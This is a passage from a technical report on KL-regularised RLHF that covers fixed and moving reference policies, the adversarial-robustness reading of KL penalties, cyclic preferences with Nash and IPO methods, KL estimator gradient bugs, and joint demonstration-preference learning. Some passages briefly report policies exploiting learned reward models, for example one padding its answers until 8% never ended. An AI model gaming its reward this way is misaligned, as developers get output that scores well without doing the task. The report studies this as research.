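Unlike the RLHF penalty, PPO's own limit compares the new policy with a recent version of it. For each token, PPO divides the new policy's probability by the recent version's. Once a rewarded token's ratio rises past a threshold, that token stops contributing to the update. In *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman say that this recent version, the proximal policy, controls the size of updates. Because the proximal policy changes during training, it doesn't keep the policy close to where it started.

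A simplified version of the limit shows what follows. Replace the threshold with a KL penalty towards the previous round's policy π_t, and suppose each round reaches its optimum:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(r(y)/β), so π_n(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(n r(y)/β)

| Rounds, with β = 1 | Fixed reference | Reference updated every round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) |
| 2 | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | (0.037, 0.163, 0.801) |
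| 5 | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | (0.000, 0.010, 0.990) |

Moving the reference means counting the same evidence again in every round. The reference limits the size of each step, but training still moves towards the policy that always answers C.

If the reference is reset to the current policy each round, stopping after n rounds gives exactly the policy that the original reference, held fixed, would give with a penalty of β/n. A developer who stops early therefore gets a Bayesian posterior, even without intending to. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the formal result covers early stopping or PPO's step limits. That doubt is reasonable for PPO, since its partial steps need not produce the same policies. But the paper also notes that explicit penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

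The prior can still affect the result of unlimited training if several answers tie for best. If B and C both earn 1 and A earns 0, the moving reference leads to (0, 0.6, 0.4), which is the reference policy conditioned on not answering A. Lambert describes evidence of a similar tendency in real training, where reinforcement learning on a model's own samples favours policies close to the starting model among those that solve a new task. The "Paris" model shows that this is not guaranteed.

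In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared fixed and moving references directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter, using three rounds of a DPO variant. In each round the model generated new solutions, and each comparison paired a solution that reached the correct final answer with one that didn't. The scores are percentages of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and on MATH, a harder set.

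| Training | β | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Fixed reference | 0.1 | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| Updated reference | 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| Updated reference | 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Updated reference | 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |

A weaker penalty doesn't seem to explain all of the gain from updating the reference. Three rounds at β = 0.1 correspond to a fixed penalty of about 0.03, but three rounds at β = 0.5 correspond to about 0.17, and that model still scored higher than the one with a fixed penalty of 0.1. Either the moving reference helps in some other way or the rounds stopped well short of their optima.

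Xiong and colleagues suspect that a moving reference suits maths because the reward is accurate and variety matters less, though variety still mattered during training. The solutions became less diverse from round to round, and including some from the previous round's model raised the final MATH score from 49.5 to 51.2. The trained models had little advantage over the SFT model when each got more than 16 attempts per problem. Training mostly made good solutions more frequent, as reweighting a prior would, and added few that the model couldn't already find.

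### Both limits in one objective

Standard RLHF with PPO uses both limits: a penalty for leaving the original model π_0 and a cap on each step away from the current policy π_t. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two increasingly conflict as π_t moves away from π_0, because the policy has to stay close to both. They replace them with a weighted sum of KL penalties:

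α KL(π‖π_0) + (1 − α) KL(π‖π_t)

Writing out the logarithms shows that this equals, up to a constant, a single KL penalty towards a policy proportional to π_0^α π_t^(1−α). The best next policy is therefore

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_0(y)^α π_t(y)^(1−α) exp(r(y)/β)

When this update is repeated, β limits each step and αβ determines the final policy, so a developer can take cautious steps without a strong prior. If π_t is proportional to π_0 exp(k r), the next policy has the same form with (1 − α)k + 1/β in place of k. For any positive α, k converges to 1/(αβ), which gives the posterior for a fixed reference with a penalty of αβ. With β = 1 and α = 0.5, the example starts at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), passes through (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) and converges to (0.037, 0.163, 0.801).

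The method of He et al. helps the policy explore answers that are unlikely under the reference policy π_0. They say that it lets the policy explore outside π_0's support, but this isn't literally possible when α is positive, because an answer with zero probability under π_0 still has zero probability under the trained policy.

On a test of helpfulness, adding the second KL penalty to PPO raised its win rate against the starting model from 80.9% to 88.4%. The full method drops reinforcement learning and instead trains on answers sampled from the current policy, as in SFT, with larger weights for answers that have high rewards or that π_0 favours. Across three tasks, it averaged a 92.4% win rate, compared with 85.2% for GRPO, a widely used alternative to PPO. Most of the lead came from summarisation, and the two methods were nearly equal on harmlessness.

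The weighted training minimises the forward KL from the target to the policy, much as GDC does. When He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to approximate the same kind of target, one version's reward collapsed during training and another version varied more between runs. This supports Korbak and colleagues' claim that the target and the way of approximating it are separate choices. It also means that the full method's results can't be attributed to the new penalty alone.

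Lowering α improved performance up to a point. Setting α to 0 removed the fixed reference and left only the moving one. The model then began to exploit the reward with needlessly long answers, and 8% of its responses never produced an end-of-text marker. In this experiment, limiting the step size was not enough to replace the fixed reference.

Lambert reports that in TMax, a 2026 recipe for training tool-using agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty for moving away from the starting model made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final version omits it. Training became unstable in runs of more than ten turns, mainly because the policy being trained had drifted from the one that generated the samples. Newer methods therefore ignore tokens on which these two policies disagree too much. Lambert adds that rewards based on checking a result are much harder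 to over-optimise than learned reward models, so there is less need for a fixed reference.

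## The penalty as protection against a wrong reward

Learned reward models make mistakes, and a policy trained on one tends to exploit them. The usual defence is to keep the policy close to a fixed reference, π_ref. The earlier interpretations of π_ref as an old reward or a prior belief do not specify which mistakes this protects against. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) proves that maximising a reward minus a convex penalty is equivalent to playing a game against an imagined adversary, who sees the policy and then alters the reward to hurt it. The choice of penalty determines which alterations the adversary can make, and therefore which mistakes the policy is protected against.

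### From a penalty to a game

The proof uses the convex conjugate, with which Ho and Ermon turned a restriction on rewards into a penalty on policies. Here the argument runs the other way. The conjugate of a penalty Ω is

Ω*(Δr) = max over μ of [ Σ μ(y) Δr(y) − Ω(μ) ]

If a policy μ earns Δr(y) for each answer and pays Ω(μ), the conjugate is the largest profit it can make. For a convex Ω that meets a mild continuity condition, taking the conjugate twice returns the original function, so the penalty is itself a maximum:

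Ω(π) = max over Δr of [ Σ π(y) Δr(y) − Ω*(Δr) ]

For the KL penalty, Brekelmans and colleagues let μ be any list of non-negative numbers, whether or not they sum to 1, and write

Ω(μ) = β Σ [ μ(y) log( μ(y) / π_ref(y) ) − μ(y) + π_ref(y) ]

where β is the strength of the penalty, the reciprocal of the paper's β. The last two terms cancel for a real policy. The profit is highest at μ(y) = π_ref(y) exp(Δr(y)/β), and substituting this back gives

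Ω*(Δr) = β [ Σ π_ref(y) exp( Δr(y)/β ) − 1 ]

Now replace the penalty in J(π) with its expression as a maximum. The minus sign in front of the penalty turns the maximum into a minimum:

J(π) = min over Δr of { Σ π(y) [ r(y) − Δr(y) ] + β [ Σ π_ref(y) exp( Δr(y)/β ) − 1 ] }

The agent chooses π to make this as large as possible. The adversary then subtracts Δr(y) from the reward of each answer y, so a negative Δr(y) raises the reward. The second term counts against the adversary. It grows exponentially with the size of a cut and is larger for answers that the reference policy gives often.

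Setting the derivative with respect to Δr(y) to zero gives the adversary's best move against a policy π:

Δr(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The adversary cuts the reward of answers that the policy gives more often than the reference does, and raises the reward of the others. With this choice the cost is β(Σ π(y) − 1), which is zero. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that a strict limit can therefore replace the cost without changing the result:

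Σ π_ref(y) exp( Δr(y)/β ) ≤ 1

The average of exp(Δr/β) over the reference policy's answers must be at most 1. The altered rewards r − Δr that satisfy this condition form the robust set.

This interpretation adds a claim about what the training protects against, but it does not change the training algorithm. The worst-case change Δr is the quantity that DPO treats as the implicit reward, and r − Δr is the modified reward that Ziegler and colleagues used to train GPT-2.

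### The game with three answers

The table shows the adversary's best move against three policies in the running example, with β = 1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Policy | Expected reward | Altered rewards of A, B and C | Expected reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.7 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.7 |
| π* | 1.350 | 1.027, 1.027, 1.027 | 1.027 |
| Always C | 2 | unlimited, unlimited, 0.391 | 0.391 |

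The last column gives the penalised objective J for each policy. Always answering C is the riskiest policy, because the adversary can cut C's reward by almost 1.609 if it raises the rewards for A and B without limit, and a policy that never gives A or B gains nothing from those increases. The adversary can't lower the reference policy's average reward with any permitted change, because the exponential is convex.

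When the agent uses π*, the adversary makes all three answers worth 1.027, which is also the maximum of the penalised objective, β log Z. The agent is then indifferent between the answers and can't gain by changing its policy, which is a standard property of an equilibrium in game theory. Brekelmans and colleagues credit the result for one-step problems to Ortega and Lee (2014) and extend it to longer tasks. The indifference does not hold for a policy that isn't optimal. At π_ref, for example, C is still worth 2 more than A, so the agent could gain by changing its policy.

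A stronger penalty gives the adversary more freedom, and the policy that is best against it earns less in the worst case.

| β | Limit on how far C's reward can fall | Worst-case reward of π* | Probability of C under π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.805 | 1.306 | 0.801 |
| 1 | 1.609 | 1.027 | 0.529 |
| 5 | 8.047 | 0.763 | 0.256 |

As β approaches zero, the adversary can hardly lower any reward, and the best policy is to always answer C. As β grows without limit, the adversary can change the rewards in any way that doesn't lower the reference policy's average reward, and the best policy is π_ref itself.

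### Which reward errors the guarantee covers

Suppose r is the reward model's score and r′ = r − Δr is the true reward, so that Δr is the amount by which the model overrates each answer. Brekelmans and colleagues' guarantee is that, for every policy and every r′ in the robust set,

Σ π(y) r′(y) ≥ J(π)

This follows from the earlier formula for the best penalised objective. If Δr were the reward, no policy could score more than β log Σ π_ref exp(Δr/β) after the KL penalty. When the sum is at most 1, this bound is zero or less, so no policy's average error can exceed its KL penalty, which therefore acts as a safety margin. In the example, the true reward of π* is at least 1.027 if the error is permitted.

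The condition excludes the errors that developers worry about most, because the adversary can't lower one answer's reward without raising another's. To lower C by 1, it must raise A and B by 0.561 each, or by some equivalent combination. A reward model that overrates C but is right about A and B falls outside the robust set. If C is really worth −2 instead of 2, the true expected reward of π* is −0.766, which is below both the guaranteed 1.027 and the −0.1 that the reference policy would have earned with no training.

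The restriction limits the adversary less on rare answers. If the reference policy gives an answer once in a thousand times, the adversary can cut its reward by 4 while raising all the others by only 0.055. This fits the usual concern that a reward model is least reliable on text the reference policy seldom produces.

We can also extend the guarantee to errors outside the set. Let M be the average of exp(Δr/β) under π_ref. Adding the constant β log M to every true reward brings the error back to the limit, so

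Σ π(y) r′(y) ≥ J(π) − β log M

If the errors on the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the shortfall β log M is s²/(2β). With s = 1, the shortfall is 0.5 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 0.1, a value of β at the upper end of the usual range for language models. Errors that average out to zero can therefore still do harm, and the guarantee gets worse quickly as the penalty weakens. If very large errors are too common, M is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, which is consistent with the failures that *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes.

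The guarantee can hold even when training lowers the true reward. Suppose A is really worth 4. The adversary may raise rewards freely, so this error is permitted, and the true reward of π* is 2.07, well above 1.027. But the reference policy would have earned 2.7. The guarantee concerns the absolute level of the reward, which comparisons do not determine. A developer usually wants to know whether the new model is better than the old one. This limits the guarantee's usefulness for RLHF, although Brekelmans and colleagues name learning from human preferences as one of the areas where their view is most relevant.

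### A reward that contains no human data

The adversary's change to the reward and the β log π_ref term in the KL penalty are both auxiliary rewards. The table compares them at π* with β = 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| log π_ref | −0.693 | −1.204 | −1.609 |
| Task reward plus log π_ref | −0.693 | −0.204 | 0.391 |
| Adversary's change, −Δr | 1.027 | 0.027 | −0.973 |
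| Task reward plus the adversary's change | 1.027 | 1.027 | 1.027 |

Both additions favour A over C. The log π_ref term is fixed before training and, with an entropy bonus, leads to π*. But the adversary's change equals log π_ref − log π, so it is zero for every answer when training starts and shifts with the policy. If a developer froze this change at π* and trained a new policy on the resulting reward, every policy would be equally good.

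The log π_ref term can carry information about what people want, but the adversary's change adds none, because it depends only on π, π_ref and β. The change is "learned" only in the sense that someone who solves a game learns the opponent's best move. It does not estimate where the reward model is wrong. If the model had overrated B and scored C correctly, the adversary would still cut C's reward the most, because C is where the policy has moved furthest above the reference.

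### Longer tasks and the grid world

In tasks with several steps, the worst-case change for the optimal policy is its advantage, which is the action's reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state, minus the soft value of the current one. Subtracting this from the reward leaves

r′(s, a) = V(s) − γ V(s′)

with an average over s′ if the next state is random. In the two-token version of the example, the altered reward is 1.027 for A, −0.496 for the token that B and C share, and 1.523 for either ending. Every answer again adds up to 1.027.

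Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, had already derived this form for a broad class of penalties. They also proved that the regularised policy is optimal, in the unregularised sense, for the worst-case reward. This second result is weak, although they find it striking, because the rewards V(s) − γV(s′) add up to V(s_0) whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal for them. This is the constant reward that explained every expert's behaviour in IRL, with potential shaping added. The useful claim concerns the worst case across the whole robust set.

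Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the theory in a small grid world where an agent receives 5 for reaching a goal and −1 for stepping in water. They trained policies with three strengths of KL penalty towards a uniform reference and calculated the adversary's change to the reward for every move. Next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for stepping onto it and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. A strong penalty makes these changes large and spreads the policy's probability over more moves, while a weak one leaves the policy almost deterministic. The agent was indifferent between moves in every state, which confirms the theory's algebra. However, they did not test the policies in a grid with altered rewards, so the experiment provides no separate evidence of robustness.

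### Does more regularisation mean more robustness?

Few papers study this question. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) lists only four earlier works that relate robustness to regularisation in reinforcement learning, and two of them reach opposite conclusions about the effect of a stronger penalty.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, studied an entropy bonus without a reference policy. Their limit on the adversary is a sum instead of an average:

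Σ exp( Δr(y)/β ) ≤ 1

No term in the sum can exceed 1, so the adversary can only raise rewards. It cannot even leave them unchanged, because with three answers the sum would then be 3. Eysenbach and Levine therefore state that maximum-entropy training is not robust with respect to the reward it is trained on. In an appendix, they report the "somewhat surprising" result that a larger entropy coefficient shrinks the set of rewards covered.

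The running example shows where this comes from. With an entropy bonus and β = 1, the highest possible value of the objective is 2.408. The adversary therefore has to give every answer a reward of 2.408, which is more than the best answer's actual reward of 2. Brekelmans and colleagues replace the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards a uniform policy, which subtracts log 3 = 1.099 from the objective without changing the optimal policy. The worst-case reward falls to 1.309 for every answer. The original reward is now in the robust set, and a stronger penalty enlarges the set.

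Both analyses are mathematically correct, and they describe the same trained policy. The KL version is easier to use because it covers the reward the developer wrote down. But the size of the robust set is a poor measure of robustness, because a constant that has no effect on behaviour can reverse the comparison.

Eysenbach and Levine also tested robustness to reward changes on four simulated control tasks. Standard and maximum-entropy training both produced policies that earned high ordinary rewards, but only the maximum-entropy policies did well on the worst-case reward. The worst-case reward is r − log π, and its average is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy. Apart from the weight on entropy, this is the objective that maximum-entropy training maximises and standard training does not.

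Their tests with physical changes are more convincing. In a peg insertion task, they searched for the hole displacement that hurt each policy's performance most. Both methods almost always succeeded when the displacement was small, but only the maximum-entropy policy still worked at 1.5 or 2 centimetres, because it had learned many routes to the hole. But these results concern altered dynamics, which do not arise in text generation.

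### Choosing the errors first

A developer who knows which reward errors are likely could derive the penalty from them. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) prove in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that this works for any chosen set of errors. The penalty for a policy is the largest loss that an error in the set could cause that policy.

Suppose the errors on A, B and C can take any values whose squares add up to at most 4. This allows a reward that overrates C by 2 and scores A and B correctly, which the KL limit excludes at β = 1. The penalty becomes 2√(Σ π(y)²), and the best policy is (0, 0.311, 0.689), with a worst-case reward of 0.177. Under the same errors, π* could earn as little as 0.090. The new penalty doesn't depend on the reference policy, so the best policy can give answer A zero probability.

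Derman and colleagues can also express the KL penalty in this way, but with a different set from the one above. In their set, as Brekelmans and colleagues describe it, each answer's altered reward can take any value at or above its worst-case value, independently of the others. In the example, every answer's altered reward must be at least 1.027. The larger robust set of Brekelmans and colleagues also includes rewards of 0.561, 1.561 and 1, which π* handles equally well. Both sets have the same worst case and give the same objective, so a penalty alone does not determine a unique set of errors.

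Sometimes the candidate rewards form a short list, as when several reward models disagree. Eysenbach and Levine tested a method for this case on ten small problems, each with five actions and five possible rewards. They searched for a single reward whose robust set contained all five, then computed the maximum-entropy policy for it. On average, this policy achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing actions at random. Optimising the lowest of the five rewards for each action achieved 56%, because this pessimistic approach commits to a single action, which one of the five rewards may score poorly.

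## The case that the three remain different methods

Every equivalence so far assumes a reward that fits what people do or choose. Some sets of choices fit no reward, which is the best reason to treat the three methods as different.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. This can happen without anyone being inconsistent. If a fifth of people rank the answers A, B, C, a fifth rank them B, C, A, a fifth rank them C, A, B, and the rest choose by tossing a coin, all three comparisons come out at 60%.

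Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference means a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A at that rate, A's reward must be 0.405 higher than B's, B's 0.405 higher than C's, and C's 0.405 higher than A's. No rewards can satisfy this, because differences around a cycle must add up to zero and these add up to 1.216. If people compare all pairs equally often, the best fit gives every answer the same reward. RLHF and DPO then return the reference policy, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), as if the comparisons had contained no information.

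The fitted reward also depends on which pairs people compare. If nobody compares A with C, the fit gives A a reward 0.811 higher than C's and predicts that people choose A 69% of the time, when they actually choose C 60% of the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and outputs the probability that people prefer the first. With enough data, the preference model can be right about every pair, whatever mix of pairs it was trained on.

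Without a reward to maximise, training needs another goal. Munos and colleagues set up a game between two policies, π and π′, in which the payoff to π is

P(π beats π′) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π′‖π_ref)

This game provably has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a policy that does at least as well as any other against an opponent that also uses it. The game still includes the reference policy and the reverse KL penalty.

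With no penalty, the equilibrium for the cycle gives each answer a probability of one third. At β = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.497, 0.241 and 0.262.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium represents a divided population better than a reward does. If the share of people who prefer C to A falls to 58%, the fitted reward ranks A highest, and a policy trained without a penalty always answers A. At 62%, the policy always answers C. Between these two cases, the unpenalised equilibrium moves only from (0.357, 0.286, 0.357) to (0.313, 0.375, 0.313). This comparison overstates the advantage of the Nash approach, because a KL penalty would also stop the reward-trained policy from jumping between extremes.

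Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first takes a weighted geometric mean of the current policy and the reference, then shifts probability towards answers that beat this mixture. The update has the same form as the one He and colleagues use to combine two KL penalties, with a win probability in place of the reward. Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). This guarantee is loose, since at β = 0.1 the bound falls to 0.1 only after about 8,000 steps.

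In a summarisation test judged by another language model, the best Nash-MD policy beat an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. A policy trained only to beat the SFT model did so 94.3% of the time but lost to the RLHF policy 85.2% of the time. Munos and colleagues warn that the test doesn't compare the two approaches fairly, because the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality.

### Win rates in place of rewards

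Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, keep the opponent fixed. Their general objective is

E[ Ψ( p(y beats y′) ) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed policy μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, this is the RLHF objective, because the log-odds are then differences in reward. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets Ψ(p) = p, so the policy maximises its win rate directly.

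DPO and IPO differ most when people agree. Suppose the reference policy and μ both give two answers equal probability, and everyone prefers the first. The Bradley-Terry model can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward, so DPO's optimum gives the second answer zero probability, however large β is. The first answer's win rate against μ is 0.75 and the second's is 0.25, so IPO gives the first answer probability σ(0.5/β), or 62% at β = 1.

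Small datasets produce this kind of agreement by chance. If people prefer one answer to another 80% of the time, three comparisons will all agree 52% of the time. IPO guards against this with a squared loss on each comparison:

( log( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) − 1/(2β) )²

IPO sets a finite target for the gap between log-ratios, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows if the comparisons all agree. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF is less prone to this problem because its reward models underfit such data in practice, which keeps the rewards finite.

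They also tested four answers, three of which formed a preference cycle. At β = 0.1, DPO favoured an answer that beats one rival 99% of the time, while IPO favoured one that beats every rival 75% of the time. They attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference, but the preferences alone can't explain the result. A Bradley-Terry fit matches each answer's average win rate in the data, so if all pairs are equally common, it ranks the answers in the same order as IPO. Both methods should have chosen IPO's answer, whose average win rate (counting a tie with itself) is 69%, against 50% for DPO's.

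A defender of the unified view can reply that IPO is still RLHF with a different reward, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves note. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines IPO as the RLHF loss with each answer's average win rate against π_ref as its reward. In the cyclic example, those rewards are 0.51, 0.47 and 0.52, and the policy at β = 0.1 is (0.542, 0.218, 0.240).

Even the Nash equilibrium fits the pattern. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, show that it satisfies

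π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y beats π) / β )

This is the soft-optimal formula, with the win rate against the policy itself as the reward. When IPO trains on fresh samples from the current policy, its average gradient is provably the same as that of a policy playing this game against itself.

The reply preserves the algebra but changes what a reward is. Against π_ref, C has the highest win rate. Against a policy that always answers B, A has the highest, at 0.6, and C has the lowest, at 0.4. The reward now depends on the opponent, whereas IRL is meant to infer a fixed property of the answers. How much this matters depends on how common cyclic preferences are. Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long debated whether individuals have them. As the example shows, though, a population can have cyclic preferences even if no individual does.

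### When log-ratios stop measuring the reward

The second argument for treating the methods as separate is that the reverse KL penalty is only partly a reward. It combines a fixed reward, β log π_ref, with an entropy bonus that depends on the current policy. No fixed reward can replace this bonus, because a policy that maximises expected reward alone mixes answers only when they tie for the highest reward. This does little to weaken the link with IRL, since maximum-entropy IRL includes the same bonus.

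Reversing the KL divergence causes more trouble. With the penalty β KL(π_ref‖π), the part that depends on π is −β Σ π_ref(y) log π(y). Adding a multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to 1 and setting the derivative to zero gives

r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = λ, so π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

In the running example with β = 1, this is the earlier policy (0.212, 0.222, 0.566), with log-ratios −0.856, −0.303 and 1.040. Someone who read these log-ratios as rewards would value B 0.553 above A and C 1.343 above B, but both differences are actually 1.

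The two penalties also behave very differently when they are weak. At β = 0.1, the reverse KL optimum gives A a probability of about five in a billion, while the forward KL optimum still gives it 2.5%.

Those who see the three as one method can reply that each penalty has its own formula for the reward. For the forward KL, the formula is r(y) = λ − β π_ref(y)/π(y), and λ cancels when two responses are compared, just as β log Z does in DPO. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the optimal policies for both directions of the KL and credits a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues with a version of DPO for the forward KL. The formula agrees with the more general result of Jeon and colleagues, in which the derivative of the penalty gives the reward.

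A policy can still contain a reward, but nobody can recover it without knowing which penalty the policy was trained with. DPO yields a score for every token because the log-ratio of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. If the penalty gives the ratio π_ref/π instead, the ratio for a whole answer is a product over tokens, so it doesn't split into token rewards in the same way.

### The same penalty in the reward or in the loss

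Developers can end up with the forward KL by accident. They can't calculate a KL divergence over every possible text, so they estimate it from samples. For an answer y drawn from π, two common estimates are

k1 = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

k3 = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1

The extra terms in k3 average to zero and usually make the estimate less noisy, so both estimates have the reverse KL as their average. But Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that a correct estimate of the KL can give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy alters the estimate for each answer and also how often each answer appears, so the gradient has two parts:

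∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k ∇log π(y) ]

If developers subtract the estimated penalty from the reward, the gradient reflects only how changing the policy affects which samples are drawn, because reinforcement learning treats rewards as fixed numbers. If they add it to the loss, the gradient reflects only how the estimate changes for samples already drawn, because automatic differentiation ignores the effect on sampling.

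For k1, the first part is E[∇log π(y)], which is zero because probabilities sum to 1. Putting k1 in the reward is therefore correct, and putting it in the loss adds only noise. For k3, the first part is −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y), which is the gradient of the forward KL. The table shows the effect of each choice when a whole answer is one action. It also includes results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) for two language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained on maths problems.

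| Estimate and place | Penalty that training applies | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | None | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π) | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | KL(π_ref‖π) | Stable |

Shah and colleagues suggest that bias and variance caused the collapse. A more specific reason may be that the forward KL has a minus sign in the third row's formula. The policy therefore improves its objective by making the reference policy's answers less likely, and the improvement has no limit as their probability approaches zero.

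The last row matters most in practice because GRPO made it popular. In the running example, this training would end at (0.212, 0.222, 0.566) instead of (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). Tang and Munos confirmed the shift in simulations with 100 possible answers. (They call KL(π_ref‖π) the reverse KL, while this report calls it the forward KL.) For longer texts, the training follows the gradient of a forward KL on each next token, averaged over contexts generated by the policy. This differs from the gradient of a KL divergence between whole answers in either direction.

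The mistake matters more the further the policy moves. The two directions of the KL divergence are nearly equal for policies that are close together, and even for π* and π_ref in the example they are 0.323 and 0.327. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths with a weak penalty, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards for the same KL divergence. But when they trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, k3 in the loss barely reduced the reverse KL, while the correct gradient reduced it steadily.

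Shah and colleagues found larger differences in ordinary training. At β = 0.05, using k1 in the reward worked better than using k3 in the loss on every task.

| Model | Relative gain on maths tests | Relative gain on science tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

The models had trained only on maths, so the science questions tested how well they generalised. The gains were uneven, and lower values of β generally gave better results, so these figures are better evidence of how to apply a penalty than of whether to use one.

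The unifying theory doesn't hold for models already trained with k3 only in the loss. Reading implicit rewards from their log-ratios would give wrong answers even if training had reached its optimum. Defenders of the theory can treat this as a programming error, and Tang and Munos call it a bug. Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy, but this doesn't correct the models already trained.

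### Good examples and ranked examples

The last argument is that IRL learns from demonstrations and preference learning from comparisons, a difference that no change of notation removes. Demonstrations show what a good answer looks like, but they give almost no information about which of two bad answers is worse, because a competent demonstrator gives neither. Comparisons can provide that ranking, but they can't show an answer better than any in the dataset.

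If demonstrations and comparisons contain different information, a learner should do better with both. Ibarz and colleagues tested this on video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Their agent first imitated human demonstrations, then improved by reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to both the demonstrations and human comparisons of short clips. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

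RLHF for language models also uses both, but in separate stages. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, instead fit one reward to everything. They maximise

w × (log-likelihood of the demonstrations) + (log-likelihood of the comparisons)

where w is a weight and the first likelihood comes from the policy that is soft-optimal for the current reward. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the reward. The demonstrations raise the reward of demonstrated answers and lower that of the policy's own samples, as in maximum-entropy IRL, while the comparisons enter through the Bradley-Terry model.

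An analysis of a one-step problem shows why joint training could help. Staged RLHF adds a reward inferred from demonstrations to one inferred from comparisons, regardless of how much data supports each. Joint training in effect averages two policies, giving more weight to the one with more data.

Suppose there are 100 demonstrations, split 50, 30 and 20 between A, B and C, and only three comparisons, in which C beats A, C beats B and B beats A. An unrestricted reward model fits these comparisons with infinite reward differences, so staged RLHF always answers C. The joint fit, with every observation counted once, gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.487, 0.300 and 0.213, barely different from the demonstrations. The joint fit is more cautious, but it keeps the policy close to the demonstrations even if they are mediocre.

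On simulated robots, Li, Zeng and colleagues used comparisons of low- and medium-quality behaviour together with high-quality demonstrations. In the hopping task, the preferred clips scored 3,025 on average and the rejected ones 2,345, while the demonstrations scored 3,560. RLHF started from a policy cloned from the demonstrations and failed to improve it, presumably because its reward model had not been trained on behaviour that good. Joint training outperformed RLHF despite starting from a random policy.

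They also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. A separate reward model scored the results at 1.167 for joint training, 0.710 for RLHF and 0.463 for DPO. With 10,000 comparisons, RLHF's score rose to 0.896 and joint training's only to 1.190, as one would expect if the demonstrations had been making up for missing comparisons. However, the demonstrations were preferred answers from a comparison dataset, so this experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of information.

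With 7-billion-parameter models, joint training averaged 64.75% on six benchmarks and DPO averaged 63.19%. A simpler method, which adds an SFT term to the DPO loss, scored 64.29% with a weight of only 0.0001 on the demonstrations. Raising the weight to 0.01 lowered the score to 63.46%. If the demonstrations had produced the gain, such a small weight should have kept the score close to DPO's. Noise or some other difference in training may therefore explain part of the gap.

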